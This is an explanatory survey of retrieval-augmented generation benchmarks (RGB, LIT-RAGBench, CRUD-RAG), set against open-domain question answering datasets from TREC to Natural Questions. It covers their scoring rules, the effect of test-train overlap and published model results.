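# Benchmarks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation: What They Measure and How They Differ from Open-Domain Question Answering

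## From open-domain question answering to retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model to answer it. Developers use RAG for subjects that the model's training could not have covered; *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples. A RAG benchmark is a set of questions, documents and scoring rules for testing whether a system uses its documents correctly. Open-domain question answering is an older task in which a system answers factual questions with no document supplied, usually by searching a large collection such as Wikipedia, and researchers score the final answer. RAG grew out of that task, and many researchers still test RAG systems on its datasets, where a high score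 can come from good use of documents or from a model that already knew the answers.

### How a RAG system answers a question

Before any question arrives, a developer cuts the collection into passages and builds an index, a structure that makes them quick to search. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and ran each through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector.

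Suppose a user then asks, "Who was awarded the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature?" (The answer is the French writer Annie Ernaux.) The system turns the question into a search query. It may use the user's words unchanged, or it may rewrite and expand them, because people usually phrase a question differently from the document that answers it. The retriever, the component that searches the collection, scores passages against the query. Some retrievers score passages by the words they share with the query, usually with the BM25 formula. Lewis, Perez and colleagues instead encoded both the query and the passages as vectors and scored each passage by the inner product of its vector and the query's, so a passage could match without repeating the question's wording.

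The system keeps the best few passages, often after another model has re-ranked them, and gives them to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Most current systems put instructions, the passages and the question in a single prompt. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes the same sequence with an optional last step, in which the system rewrites or fact-checks the answer.

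The 2020 system combined its passages differently. Its generator read each passage separately, together with the question, and the system weighted the results:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the k best passages, and Lewis, Perez and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10. Suppose the retriever gives a report on the 2022 prize a weight of 0.7 and a report on the 2021 prize a weight of 0.3, and the generator would write "Annie Ernaux" with probability 0.9 after reading the 2022 report and 0.1 after reading the 2021 report. The total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The 2021 report does not mention Ernaux, so the 0.1 has to come from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training rather than from a retrieved passage. The generator also uses that knowledge when it reads the 2022 report, and the answer does not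 show how much of the 0.9 comes from it.

In 2020, Lewis, Perez and colleagues trained the query encoder and the generator together on question-answer pairs. Developers now usually add retrieval to an already trained language model without changing its weights. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

### Question answering from TREC to Natural Questions

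The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a question-answering track in 1999. According to NIST's *Overview* of that year's track, it was the first large-scale evaluation of question answering on unrestricted subjects, and the most accurate systems answered more than two thirds of the questions. Fairly simple word matching was enough when systems could return 250 bytes of text, about a paragraph, but they needed more elaborate processing when the limit was 50 bytes.

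Under the rules in NIST's *Common Elements among Tasks*, a TREC system had to return both an answer and the news article it came from, and the article had to support the answer. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, lists the four labels assessors used by then: correct, inexact (the answer contains extra words), unsupported and wrong. In one of Lin's examples, the response to "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?" was Jack Johnson, which is right, but the attached article was about Joe Louis and mentioned Johnson only as a predecessor. The article doesn't establish that Johnson was the first, so the response counts as unsupported.

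How much this mattered depended on the scoring. According to NIST's *QA Judgments*, strict scoring counted unsupported answers as wrong, while lenient scoring counted them as right. Some teams took their answers from the web and then looked for an article in the TREC collection to attach. Lin cites one such system that found no supporting article for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers, so lenient scoring could inflate a result by as much as a third.

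According to NIST's *Overview* of the 2001 TREC question answering track, the organisers stopped guaranteeing that year that the collection held an answer, and a system could reply "NIL" to indicate that there was none. NIST's *Question Source* counts 49 questions with no answer in the collection, in a test set of 500. TREC was therefore grading both document support and abstention (declining to answer because the evidence is missing) two decades before RAG benchmarks did.

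These checks needed people, and the automatic substitutes were poor. Lin had a person answer the first hundred questions of the 2002 test from the collection, then scored the answers with the files that NIST released for automatic scoring. The answers should have scored nearly perfectly, but the strict score was 0.53. NIST's lists held about four supporting articles per question and left out many others that also supported the answers.

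The datasets that followed were much larger, and researchers scored answers by comparing strings. *SQuAD* (2016), which has more than 100,000 questions, each about a given paragraph, used the two measures that are still standard. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Annie Ernaux", the answer "the French writer Annie Ernaux" has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67 and its exact match is zero. If a question has several references, the program uses the highest F1, and it then averages the scores over all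 questions. People who answered SQuAD's test questions scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and they lost points mostly by including or leaving out inessential words.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi et al., 2017) pairs 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts with evidence documents that were gathered separately, six per question on average. *HotpotQA* (Yang et al., 2018) contains 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia. Most are multi-hop, meaning that the answer requires combining facts from two or more places. For example, one question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. One article identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and another names the band, Malfunkshun. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, so that systems could be scored on their evidence. *Natural Questions*, published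 by Google researchers in 2019, consists of questions people had typed into a search engine, with answers that crowd workers marked in Wikipedia articles.

These datasets came with documents. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, removed the documents and tested systems on "open versions" of five datasets, where the system had to find evidence in all of Wikipedia. BM25 was good enough on datasets whose question writers already knew the answer. On datasets whose questioners were seeking an answer, a learned retriever beat BM25 by up to 19 points of exact match. Scoring on these open versions compares the answer with a reference string and ignores the supporting document, much like TREC's lenient measure.

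### What a right answer leaves open

A system with no documents could do respectably on such a test. Lewis, Perez and colleagues compared RAG with T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model that answered from parametric knowledge alone. T5's best closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.6%, against 44.5% for RAG. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time. Lewis, Perez and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy words from a passage, since a passage may hold clues without holding the answer. But some of those answers will have come from memory, and exact match does not distinguish them from answers inferred from clues.

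A system can also answer some test questions correctly by repeating answers it saw in training. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test questions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (an earlier set of search-engine questions) with their training questions. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers also occurred as answers in the training data. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset, and for 28% to 34% of them found a training question that asked the same thing and had the same answer. Most of these repeats differed by only a word or two. For example, the Natural Questions test set includes "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its training set includes "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

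Splitting the test set by overlap changes how capable the systems of 2020 appear. The figures below are exact-match percentages on Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (retrieval) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (retrieval) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
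| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last row is a program that looks up the most similar training question and returns its answer. It matched BART, a neural model that scored 0.8% on questions whose answers it had not seen in training. The table also shows that the overall score is a poor measure of the value of retrieval. RAG led T5 by 8 points overall, but it trailed by more than 6 on questions repeated from training and led by 15 on questions with nothing repeated. Retrieval helped most clearly on questions that could not be answered from memory, and the overall score averages these with all the others.

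Developers who don't fine-tune the language model avoid this leak but still face a broader one. Tang and colleagues point out that public test questions may appear in a model's training data, and that the Wikipedia snapshots used in the usual datasets are older than the models now being tested, so part of every score comes from what the model remembers from training.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes nearer to testing document use. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and put questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" to the same RAG model with a Wikipedia index from each date. Accuracy was 70% for the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% for the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, it fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The model and the questions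 stayed the same, so the documents must have determined most of the answers.

### One question with five sets of documents

Most RAG benchmarks likewise keep the question fixed and change the documents. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the Nobel question to illustrate its benchmark, RGB. The question is a good example because the wrong documents are easy to mistake for the right ones.

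The example needs three kinds of document. A gold document contains the evidence needed for the correct answer, here a news report on Ernaux's award. A distractor is on the subject of the question but does not contain the answer, such as a report on the 2021 prize, which went to Abdulrazak Gurnah. A counterfactual document has been altered to state something false, such as a report edited to name Haruki Murakami as the 2022 winner.

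| Documents supplied | Behaviour wanted | What an open-domain test records |
|---|---|---|
| None | Name Ernaux if the model knows; otherwise admit ignorance | "Ernaux" is right; an admission of ignorance is as wrong as a bad guess |
| Gold document | Name Ernaux, on the strength of the report | "Ernaux" is right, exactly as with no documents |
| Gold document and 2021 reports | Name Ernaux and pass over Gurnah | "Ernaux" is right; "Gurnah" is wrong, with no sign of what caused the mistake |
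| Only the 2021 reports | Decline, because the documents do not contain the answer | Declining is wrong, the same as "Gurnah"; "Ernaux" from memory is right |
| Report naming Murakami | Point out the error and name Ernaux, if the model knows | "Ernaux" is right, whether or not the reply mentions the error; "Murakami" is wrong |

A model that ignores every document and always answers "Annie Ernaux" scores five out of five on an open-domain test. A model that has never encountered the 2022 prize and follows its documents closely scores two. It names Ernaux when it has the gold document, with or without the 2021 reports, and declines when it has only the 2021 reports or no documents. Given the altered report, it repeats Murakami's name because it can't detect the error. Yet it would be the better choice for a company's private files, where memory is no help. Chen and colleagues built RGB from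 what was then the latest news to keep memory out of the result, but a model released in 2026 has very probably read about Ernaux many times and could answer from memory.

The right behaviour in the last two rows is debatable. A user who just wants the winner's name is better served by "Ernaux" from memory than by a refusal, but a user who must trace every statement to a source needs the refusal, which RGB counts as correct. For the altered report, RGB expects the model to say that the documents contain factual errors and to correct them, and the instructions warn the model that this may happen. TREC's assessors had followed the opposite rule. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* states that they accepted an answer that the document supported even when the document was wrong, so "Murakami" would have passed. Benchmarks that score faithfulness are consistent with TREC's rule, because they measure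 whether the supplied documents support everything the answer says, whether or not it is true.

### Open-domain datasets in current RAG research

The line between the two kinds of test has been blurred since before the term "RAG" was coined. HotpotQA, a dataset from 2018, has two settings. In the "distractor" setting, which matches the third row of the table above, the system receives the two gold paragraphs for a question, shuffled with eight others retrieved from Wikipedia. In the "full wiki" setting, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article. A reported "HotpotQA accuracy" may therefore come from either kind of test.

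RAG papers still rely on open-domain datasets. Tang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate agentic systems "almost exclusively" on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, PopQA (questions about lesser-known subjects) and two other multi-hop sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. In a typical case, *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 HotpotQA questions among its tests of a system that builds a network of linked facts from text before answering. There are sensible reasons to use these datasets, since string matching takes almost no compute, the document collection stays the same, and researchers can compare their results with years of published ones.

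However, these datasets poorly represent how RAG is used in practice. In all six, the evidence for a question is a sentence or two, and the collection is public and never changes, so no score reflects how well a system keeps its index up to date. The evidence is also short enough for a current model to read without much help from a retriever. In the comparison that Tang and colleagues cite, a model that read the long text directly beat retrieval by 3.6% to 13.1% on average, at a much higher cost. TREC has returned to the subject with a RAG track, held every year since 2024, and *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes one team's entry.

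Researchers can still learn something about retrieval from the open-domain sets if they run the same questions with no documents, with the retrieved documents and with the gold documents. Tang and colleagues recommend this comparison but caution that a model may answer from memory even when given the gold document. They would credit a right answer to retrieval only if the model could not answer without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. The Nobel question no longer passes that test for most models, because they can name Ernaux without any documents.

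## Choosing the abilities to test

Before writing any questions, a benchmark builder has to decide what a system should be able to do with its documents. Chen and colleagues based RGB on the ways retrieval goes wrong, when a search returns distractors, false documents, or nothing that answers the question. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) based *LIT-RAGBench* on the kinds of reading that business documents require, such as finding a figure in a table or deciding whether a rule applies. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) based *CRUD-RAG* on four jobs a user might want done, only one of which is answering questions. The same model can look strong on one of these benchmarks and weak on another.

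### RGB: four ways retrieval goes wrong

RGB tests the generator alone. Each model gets a question and five documents that Chen and colleagues chose in advance, and only the mix of documents changes from test to test.

| Ability | Documents supplied | Behaviour wanted | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness | Gold documents and distractors | Give the answer | Accuracy: the share of replies that contain the reference answer |
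| Negative rejection (abstention) | Distractors only | Decline | Rejection rate: the share of replies that decline |
| Information integration | Gold documents for each part of a question, with or without distractors | Answer every part | Accuracy, as above |
| Counterfactual robustness | Documents altered to state a false answer | Report the error and give the true answer | Error detection rate, and error correction rate among the detected errors |

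This accuracy measure is looser than SQuAD's exact match. It only requires the reference answer to appear somewhere in the reply, so a full sentence can pass, and so can a reply that gives both the right answer and a wrong one.

All four tests use the same prompt, which warns the model that the documents may contain noise or factual errors and specifies two replies. If the documents lack the answer, the model should write "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." If they contain mistakes, it should write "There are factual errors in the provided documents." and then the correct answer. Models often declined in their own words instead, so Chen and colleagues counted refusals and detected errors in two ways, by looking for the specified sentence and by having ChatGPT read the reply.

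To make the questions, Chen and colleagues gave recent news articles to ChatGPT, which wrote an event, a question and an answer for each. People then checked the answers and removed questions whose evidence would be hard to find with a search engine. For each remaining question, Google's search interface returned ten web pages and a snippet from each. The researchers cut the pages into passages of at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a retrieval model picked the 30 passages closest to the question. They labeled the passages and snippets that contained the answer as gold documents and the rest as distractors.

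Sorting passages by whether they contain the answer is easy, but it can cause two kinds of error. A passage may contain the right name without supporting the claim, like TREC's article about Joe Louis. Another may give the answer in different words and end up among the distractors, where a model that uses it correctly would lose a mark on the rejection test. In March 2024 the RGB team released revised files for the base questions, having removed wrongly sorted documents of both kinds, added some gold documents and corrected some answers. The 2023 results come from the original files, which are still available, so two RGB scores are comparable only if both come from the same version.

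The other two tests needed their own questions. For information integration, Chen and colleagues broadened existing questions. For example, "Who won the MVP of Super Bowl 2023?" became a question about the winners in both 2022 and 2023. For counterfactual robustness, unlike in the other tests, they looked for facts the model already knew. ChatGPT wrote questions and answers from its own knowledge, and people verified them. The team then retrieved documents and manually replaced the true answers in them with false ones.

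The benchmark has 600 base questions, plus 200 for integration and 200 for counterfactual robustness, half in English and half in Chinese. An English score therefore uses 300 questions for noise and rejection, and 100 each for integration and counterfactual robustness.

### What RGB found in 2023, and what newer models do

Chen and colleagues tested six models, all from 2022 or 2023. These are the English results, in percent. One rejection column shows refusals that used the fixed sentence, and the other shows responses that ChatGPT judged to be refusals.

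| Model | Accuracy, noise ratio 0 | Accuracy, noise ratio 0.8 | Rejection, fixed sentence | Rejection, ChatGPT's judgement | Integration, noise ratio 0 | Integration, noise ratio 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.33 | 76.00 | 24.67 | 45.00 | 55 | 34 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 93.67 | 70.67 | 9.00 | 25.00 | 45 | 35 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33 | 57.33 | 10.33 | 41.33 | 34 | 21 |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.67 | 60.33 | 17.00 | 33.33 | 60 | 43 |
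| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.33 | 73.67 | 31.00 | 35.67 | 55 | 37 |
| BELLE-7B | 83.33 | 64.67 | 5.67 | 32.33 | 40 | 24 |

With five documents, a noise ratio of 0.8 means one gold document and four distractors. ChatGPT's accuracy fell gradually to 90.00% at a ratio of 0.6 and then dropped to 76.00% at 0.8. Distractors do mislead the model, which is the usual explanation, but each one also replaces a gold document. The answer may appear five times at a ratio of 0 but appears in only one document at 0.8, so the sharp drop could come partly from the loss of that repetition. RGB has no condition that adds distractors while keeping the number of gold documents the same.

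The wrong answers give better evidence that distractors matter. Chen and colleagues traced them to three causes, with examples from ChatGLM2-6B:

- Long-distance information. Asked whom Iga Swiatek beat to win the 2022 Qatar Open, the model named Ons Jabeur, whom she had beaten at the US Open. The gold document named the tournament once, at the beginning, and the beaten finalist, Anett Kontaveit, much further on.
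- Evidence uncertainty. Asked for the name of Apple's headset, the model answered "Apple Reality Pro", which was a prediction from before the launch. The gold document gave the real name, Vision Pro.
- Concept confusion. Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, the model gave automotive revenue, $16.86 billion, instead of total revenue, $18.76 billion.

A builder would treat these cases differently. Longer passages or better handling of pronouns might help with Swiatek, and a filter on publication date with the headset, but the accuracy score counts them all as the same mistake. Tan, Jiao and colleagues make a related objection in *PRGB Benchmark*, that tests of broad aspects such as noise robustness lack a systematic, detailed account of how a model uses its documents.

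On the rejection test, the best English result was ChatGPT's 45%, and that is by ChatGPT's own judgement of the replies. By the fixed sentence the best was Qwen-7B-Chat's 31%. The gap between the two counts has a practical side. If a developer's program watches for an agreed sentence in order to trigger another search, it would have missed almost half of ChatGPT's refusals and more than four fifths of BELLE-7B's. When models did answer, they often took the nearest thing on offer. Asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, ChatGLM2-6B answered Germany from a report on the 2018 Games. (It was Norway.)

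Integration was difficult even without distractors. The best English score was Vicuna-7B's 60%, and at a noise ratio of 0.4 the best was 43%. Chen and colleagues found that the decline became statistically significant at a ratio of 0.4 on these questions, compared with 0.8 on single-answer questions. They suggest that the documents for one half of a question act as noise for the other half. Of ChatGLM2-6B's errors without distractors, 38% were of the kinds already described. In another 28%, the model gave one half's answer to both halves, for example by placing France and Germany in the same World Cup group. In 28% it answered only one half, and in 6% it matched a document to the wrong half, for example by naming CODA, the 2022 winner, as the Best Picture of 2023.

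RGB's integration questions each combine two independent lookups. For example, the 2023 Super Bowl MVP can be found without knowing the 2022 one. HotpotQA's question about Mother Love Bone, by contrast, requires the reader to identify the singer first. A low score on RGB's test therefore points to a failure to keep track of two requests, while a high score is little evidence of an ability to follow chains of reasoning.

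For the counterfactual test, Chen and colleagues kept only models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly without documents. In English, only ChatGPT qualified. It answered 89% correctly from memory but 9% with the altered documents. By ChatGPT's own judgement, it noticed the error on 7 of 100 questions and then answered 4 of those correctly, which gives the published correction rate of 57.14%. Chen and colleagues concede that RAG was never meant to fix errors in documents, since it assumes that the model lacks the knowledge. The score also depends on RGB's disputed rule that a model should overrule a false document.

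Later models do much better on two or three of these tests. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on RGB. With the original prompt and documents, its accuracy did not fall as the noise ratio rose. It scored 82% on integration without distractors and 80% at a noise ratio of 0.4. With altered documents, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 96% when it answered from memory, and it reported errors in 77% of cases. Abstention improved far less. GPT-4o-mini declined to answer less than 43% of the time under every prompt they tried.

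Some of that improvement may come from memory, since a 2024 model could have seen the news articles in RGB during training. Amamou and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's resistance to noise to its stored knowledge. Memory would also explain the weak rejection result, because a model that remembers the answer may give it, and RGB counts that as a failure to decline. Some newer models are still vulnerable to distractors. *ARMOR* (2026), which describes a training method for small models, tests performance with five documents as the noise ratio rises from 0 to 100%. The comparison methods lost accuracy steeply, while the specially trained model was still 69% correct at a ratio of 80%.

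Amamou and colleagues also give a good reason to report the abilities separately. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn the five documents into a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the relations between them, and had the models answer from the graph using RGB's own prompt. GPT-3.5's integration score without distractors rose from 55% to 84%, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with altered documents fell from 71% to 11%. An average of the four abilities would have hidden that the graph helped one ability and hurt another. The integration gain should also be interpreted with some care, since GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, had read the documents and linked their contents before GPT-3.5 saw the question.

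### LIT-RAGBench: several kinds of reading in one question

Every RGB question asks for a name, date or figure that some document states outright. A company's staff will ask other kinds of questions about its files, so Itai and colleagues, most of whom work at the Japanese company neoAI, built LIT-RAGBench around failures they considered typical of workplace use. Like RGB, it tests only the generator. Its five categories, which give it its name, are logic, integration, table, reasoning and abstention.

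| Category | What it covers | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Facts from two or three documents | Compare designers' pay at two companies | 12 |
| Reasoning | Multi-hop questions; calculation | Work out a company's 2024 rank from its 2025 rank and the change since | 23 |
| Logic | Equivalent expressions; numerical ranges; membership of a class | Decide whether a ban on electronic devices covers wireless earphones | 30 |
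| Table | Tables in HTML, HTML with merged cells, Markdown and CSV | Find one product's sales in a given year | 31 |
| Abstention | Missing evidence; contradictory documents; text cut off between passages | Decline because no document is relevant | 60 |

The column of questions adds up to 156, although the benchmark has only 114, because a question can belong to two categories. Of the 54 answerable questions, 12 test a single skill and 42 test two skills from different categories. One of these 42 asks which research theme on marine plastic the company GreenWave had adopted in 2024. According to the first document, GreenWave works with Seikai University and their project won a certain grant. The second document is a table of that grant's projects, in which the university's name is in a merged cell spanning two rows. The model has to use the first document to identify the university and then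 read the correct row of the table, so the question counts under both reasoning and table.

All the companies, products and people in the benchmark, including GreenWave, are fictional, so that a model cannot answer from memory. Three native Japanese speakers wrote the scenarios and documents with help from GPT-5, and two of them reviewed every item. Each question comes with at least eight documents of about 512 tokens in random order, including distractors that share keywords with the question. The prompt instructs the model to answer from the documents and to say so when they don't contain the evidence.

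To get unanswerable questions, Itai and colleagues took the same 54 questions and removed the gold documents. They added three questions with contradictory documents and three with text cut off between passages. Pairing answerable and unanswerable versions of the same questions is the best feature of the design, because a model that always declined would get nearly everything right under abstention and nothing right anywhere else. RGB's rejection test also uses the same questions as its noise test, but Chen and colleagues did not report how often models declined when the documents contained the answer.

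Itai and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025. They used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge to grade each reply as consistent or inconsistent with the reference answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on the English version. GPT-5 translated that version from the Japanese, and people then checked it. The last column gives the over-abstention rate, the share of the 54 answerable questions that a model wrongly declined to answer, averaged over the English and Japanese versions.

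| Model | Integration | Reasoning | Logic | Table | Abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 73.9 | 90.0 | 83.9 | 93.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0 | 69.6 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 73.9 | 83.3 | 71.0 | 81.7 | 4.6 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 83.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 73.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 93.3 | 8.3 |
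| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.3 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.7 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 96.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 69.6 | 83.3 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 26.1 | 50.0 | 32.3 | 83.3 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 60.9 | 70.0 | 58.1 | 91.7 | 15.7 |
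| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 83.3 | 78.3 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 90.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 75.0 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 77.4 | 91.7 | 12.0 |

No model reached 90% overall, and it is less certain which came first. Itai and colleagues rank GPT-5 first with 0.872 and define the overall score as the average of the five category scores. But by that definition, GPT-5's English score is 0.849 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 0.872. Pooling all 156 entries in the categories does give the published figure for GPT-5, which got 136 right. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got 136 right, so the two tie in English when the entries are pooled. Pooling gives abstention 38% of the weight, while averaging gives it 20%. Neither method is neutral, because the right weight for abstention depends on how often a real system will face a question that its documents can't answer.

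The category scores are also coarse. There are only 12 integration questions, so the difference between GPT-4.1's 100% and GPT-5's 83.3% is two questions, and a result of 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 95%. Itai and colleagues name the small sample as a main limitation. The larger gaps are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest abstention score and nearly the lowest scores on logic and tables because it often declined to answer even when it had the evidence, with an over-abstention rate of 25.9%. Llama 3.1 8B has similar scores in the last two columns, but it also did badly on integration, where Claude Sonnet 4 got 11 of 12 questions right. Itai and colleagues suspect that weaker models decline because they cannot work out the answer.

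Their account of the errors is more useful to a developer than the ranking is. Most models could read plain rows and columns but had trouble with merged cells. When a table was longer than 512 tokens and had to be split, nearly all models failed to extract the data, even though the builders had repeated the header in each piece. The pieces arrived in shuffled order, and models often declined to answer. In a comparison of meeting-room prices at three companies, a model gave one company's basic fee and ignored the additional notes in its price list. Some failures resulted from the marking. When asked for a data allowance in gigabytes, some models answered "500 MB", which the judge marked wrong because the expected answer was "0.5 GB".

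Questions that combine skills are closer to real use, but they make it harder to tell which skill caused a wrong answer, even though the categories were meant to show this. A wrong answer to the GreenWave question lowers both the reasoning score and the table score, whichever step went wrong. The benchmark has only 12 single-skill questions, too few to measure each skill well on its own, so it can't show whether combining two skills is harder than their separate difficulty would predict. A benchmark builder could test this by writing three versions of each scenario, one for each skill and one for both.

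### CRUD-RAG: dividing by task

Lyu and colleagues object that RGB, like Natural Questions, tests only question answering, since a setting that works well for questions may work badly for other tasks. They built a Chinese-language benchmark of 36,166 items, with four groups of tasks named after the basic database operations create, read, update and delete.

| Operation | Task | Items |
|---|---|---|
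| Create | Continue a news article from its first half | 10,728 |
| Read | Answer questions from one, two or three articles | 9,580 |
| Update | Correct the false statements in a text | 5,130 |
| Delete | Summarise a news event from related reports | 10,728 |

"Delete" is a loose name for summarising, chosen because a summary removes redundant material. For this task, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the event in an article and a reference summary of the article. The team then searched the web for ten related reports, added them to the collection and removed the original article, so a system has to rebuild the summary from other outlets' coverage. Unlike the other two benchmarks, this one has no ready-made sets of documents. The system has to search a collection of 86,834 articles, so a bad result can come from the retriever as well as the generator.

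The question-answering part follows RGB's method for single articles. For two and three articles, GPT-4 first listed what related reports had in common and where they differed, then wrote a question that needed all of them, such as how soybean futures would move given one report on the crop and another on the weather. This addresses a fair criticism by Lyu and colleagues, who say RGB's questions can be answered by direct extraction. Annotators reviewed a fifth of the dataset and found that 5.8% of the questions needed rewording, though they were checking for natural and accurate phrasing and spent about 20 seconds on each question.

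CRUD-RAG's "Update" task and RGB's counterfactual test both involve correcting errors, but they are nearly the reverse of each other. In "Update", the model should use the documents to correct false statements in the user's text, whereas in RGB's test it should use its memory to correct false documents. Both could appear as "error correction" in a summary table, even though a model that trusts its documents completely would do well on "Update" and fail the counterfactual test.

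Most of these outputs are long, and Lyu and colleagues compare them with a reference text. They use standard measures of overlap and similarity to compare the overall wording. To check the facts, they adapted a method they call RAGQuestEval, in which a program writes questions about the names and noun phrases in the reference and tries to answer them from the system's text. Recall is the share of questions it can answer, and precision is the average F1 score of those answers against the reference. If the system's text answers two questions out of three, with F1 scores of 0.5 and 1, recall is 0.67 and precision is 0.75.

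The results support the main claim that the best settings depend on the task. Lyu and colleagues varied the length of the passages while keeping the total text given to GPT-3.5 at 1,024 tokens. As passages grew from 64 to 512 tokens, recall on three-article questions rose steadily from 48% to 57%. On single-article questions, recall peaked at 72% with 256-token passages, then fell to 69%. For summaries, longer passages brought in more of the key facts (recall rose from 44% to 50%) but slightly more errors (precision fell from 68% to 66%). Error correction worked best with the shortest passages by the overlap measures, probably because most of the errors were single words or names. The encoder that did worst on single-article questions did best on most measures of error correction. A developer who tuned a system on RGB-style questions would not learn from them that the settings were wrong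 for summaries.

The "create" task is the weak part of CRUD-RAG. GPT-3.5's recall was about 25%, and no model did much better. A news story can continue in many legitimate ways, but each answer is scored only against what the journalist wrote, so low scores are weak evidence of poor retrieval or writing. CRUD-RAG also contains no questions that the system should decline and no false documents, so dividing by task leaves out much of what RGB tests.

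Lyu and colleagues added two newer models in 2024. On three-article questions, GPT-4o covered more of the reference's facts than GPT-4 had (recall of 64% against 56%) but matched those facts less closely (precision of 44% against 48%). They concluded that the benchmark was still challenging for that year's models.

A search in early December 2026 found no published scores for current models on any of the three benchmarks. The newest results were for GPT-4o-mini on RGB, GPT-5 on LIT-RAGBench, and GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B on CRUD-RAG. LIT-RAGBench would be the easiest to run on current models, because it has only 114 questions and its documents are already chosen. Its results would also be the most informative, because its companies are fictional and a model could not have learned about them from the news. However, a model could have been trained on the benchmark itself, which Itai and colleagues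 have published.

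## Choosing which part of the system to test

RGB and LIT-RAGBench test the generator alone, while CRUD-RAG tests the retriever and generator together. A benchmark can also test the retriever alone. Developers who want to know which part to fix usually need all three results.

### Generator, retriever or whole pipeline

When researchers test the generator alone by giving it only the gold documents, the score is the model's gold-document accuracy. Every wrong answer then comes from the generator, apart from marking errors. But the test doesn't measure whether a real retriever would have found those documents.

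Testing the retriever alone requires a list of gold documents for each question but no generated answers. The usual measure is recall at k, the share of a question's gold documents that appear among the first k results, averaged over all questions. If a question has two gold documents and one of them is in the first five results, recall at 5 is 0.5 for that question. Some papers use a looser measure that counts a question as a success if any gold document appears, which would give 1 here. Incomplete lists, like NIST's for TREC, distort recall at k because a retriever gets no credit for returning an unlisted article, even if the article contains the answer. Recall also ignores distractors retrieved along with the gold documents, though they may mislead the generator.

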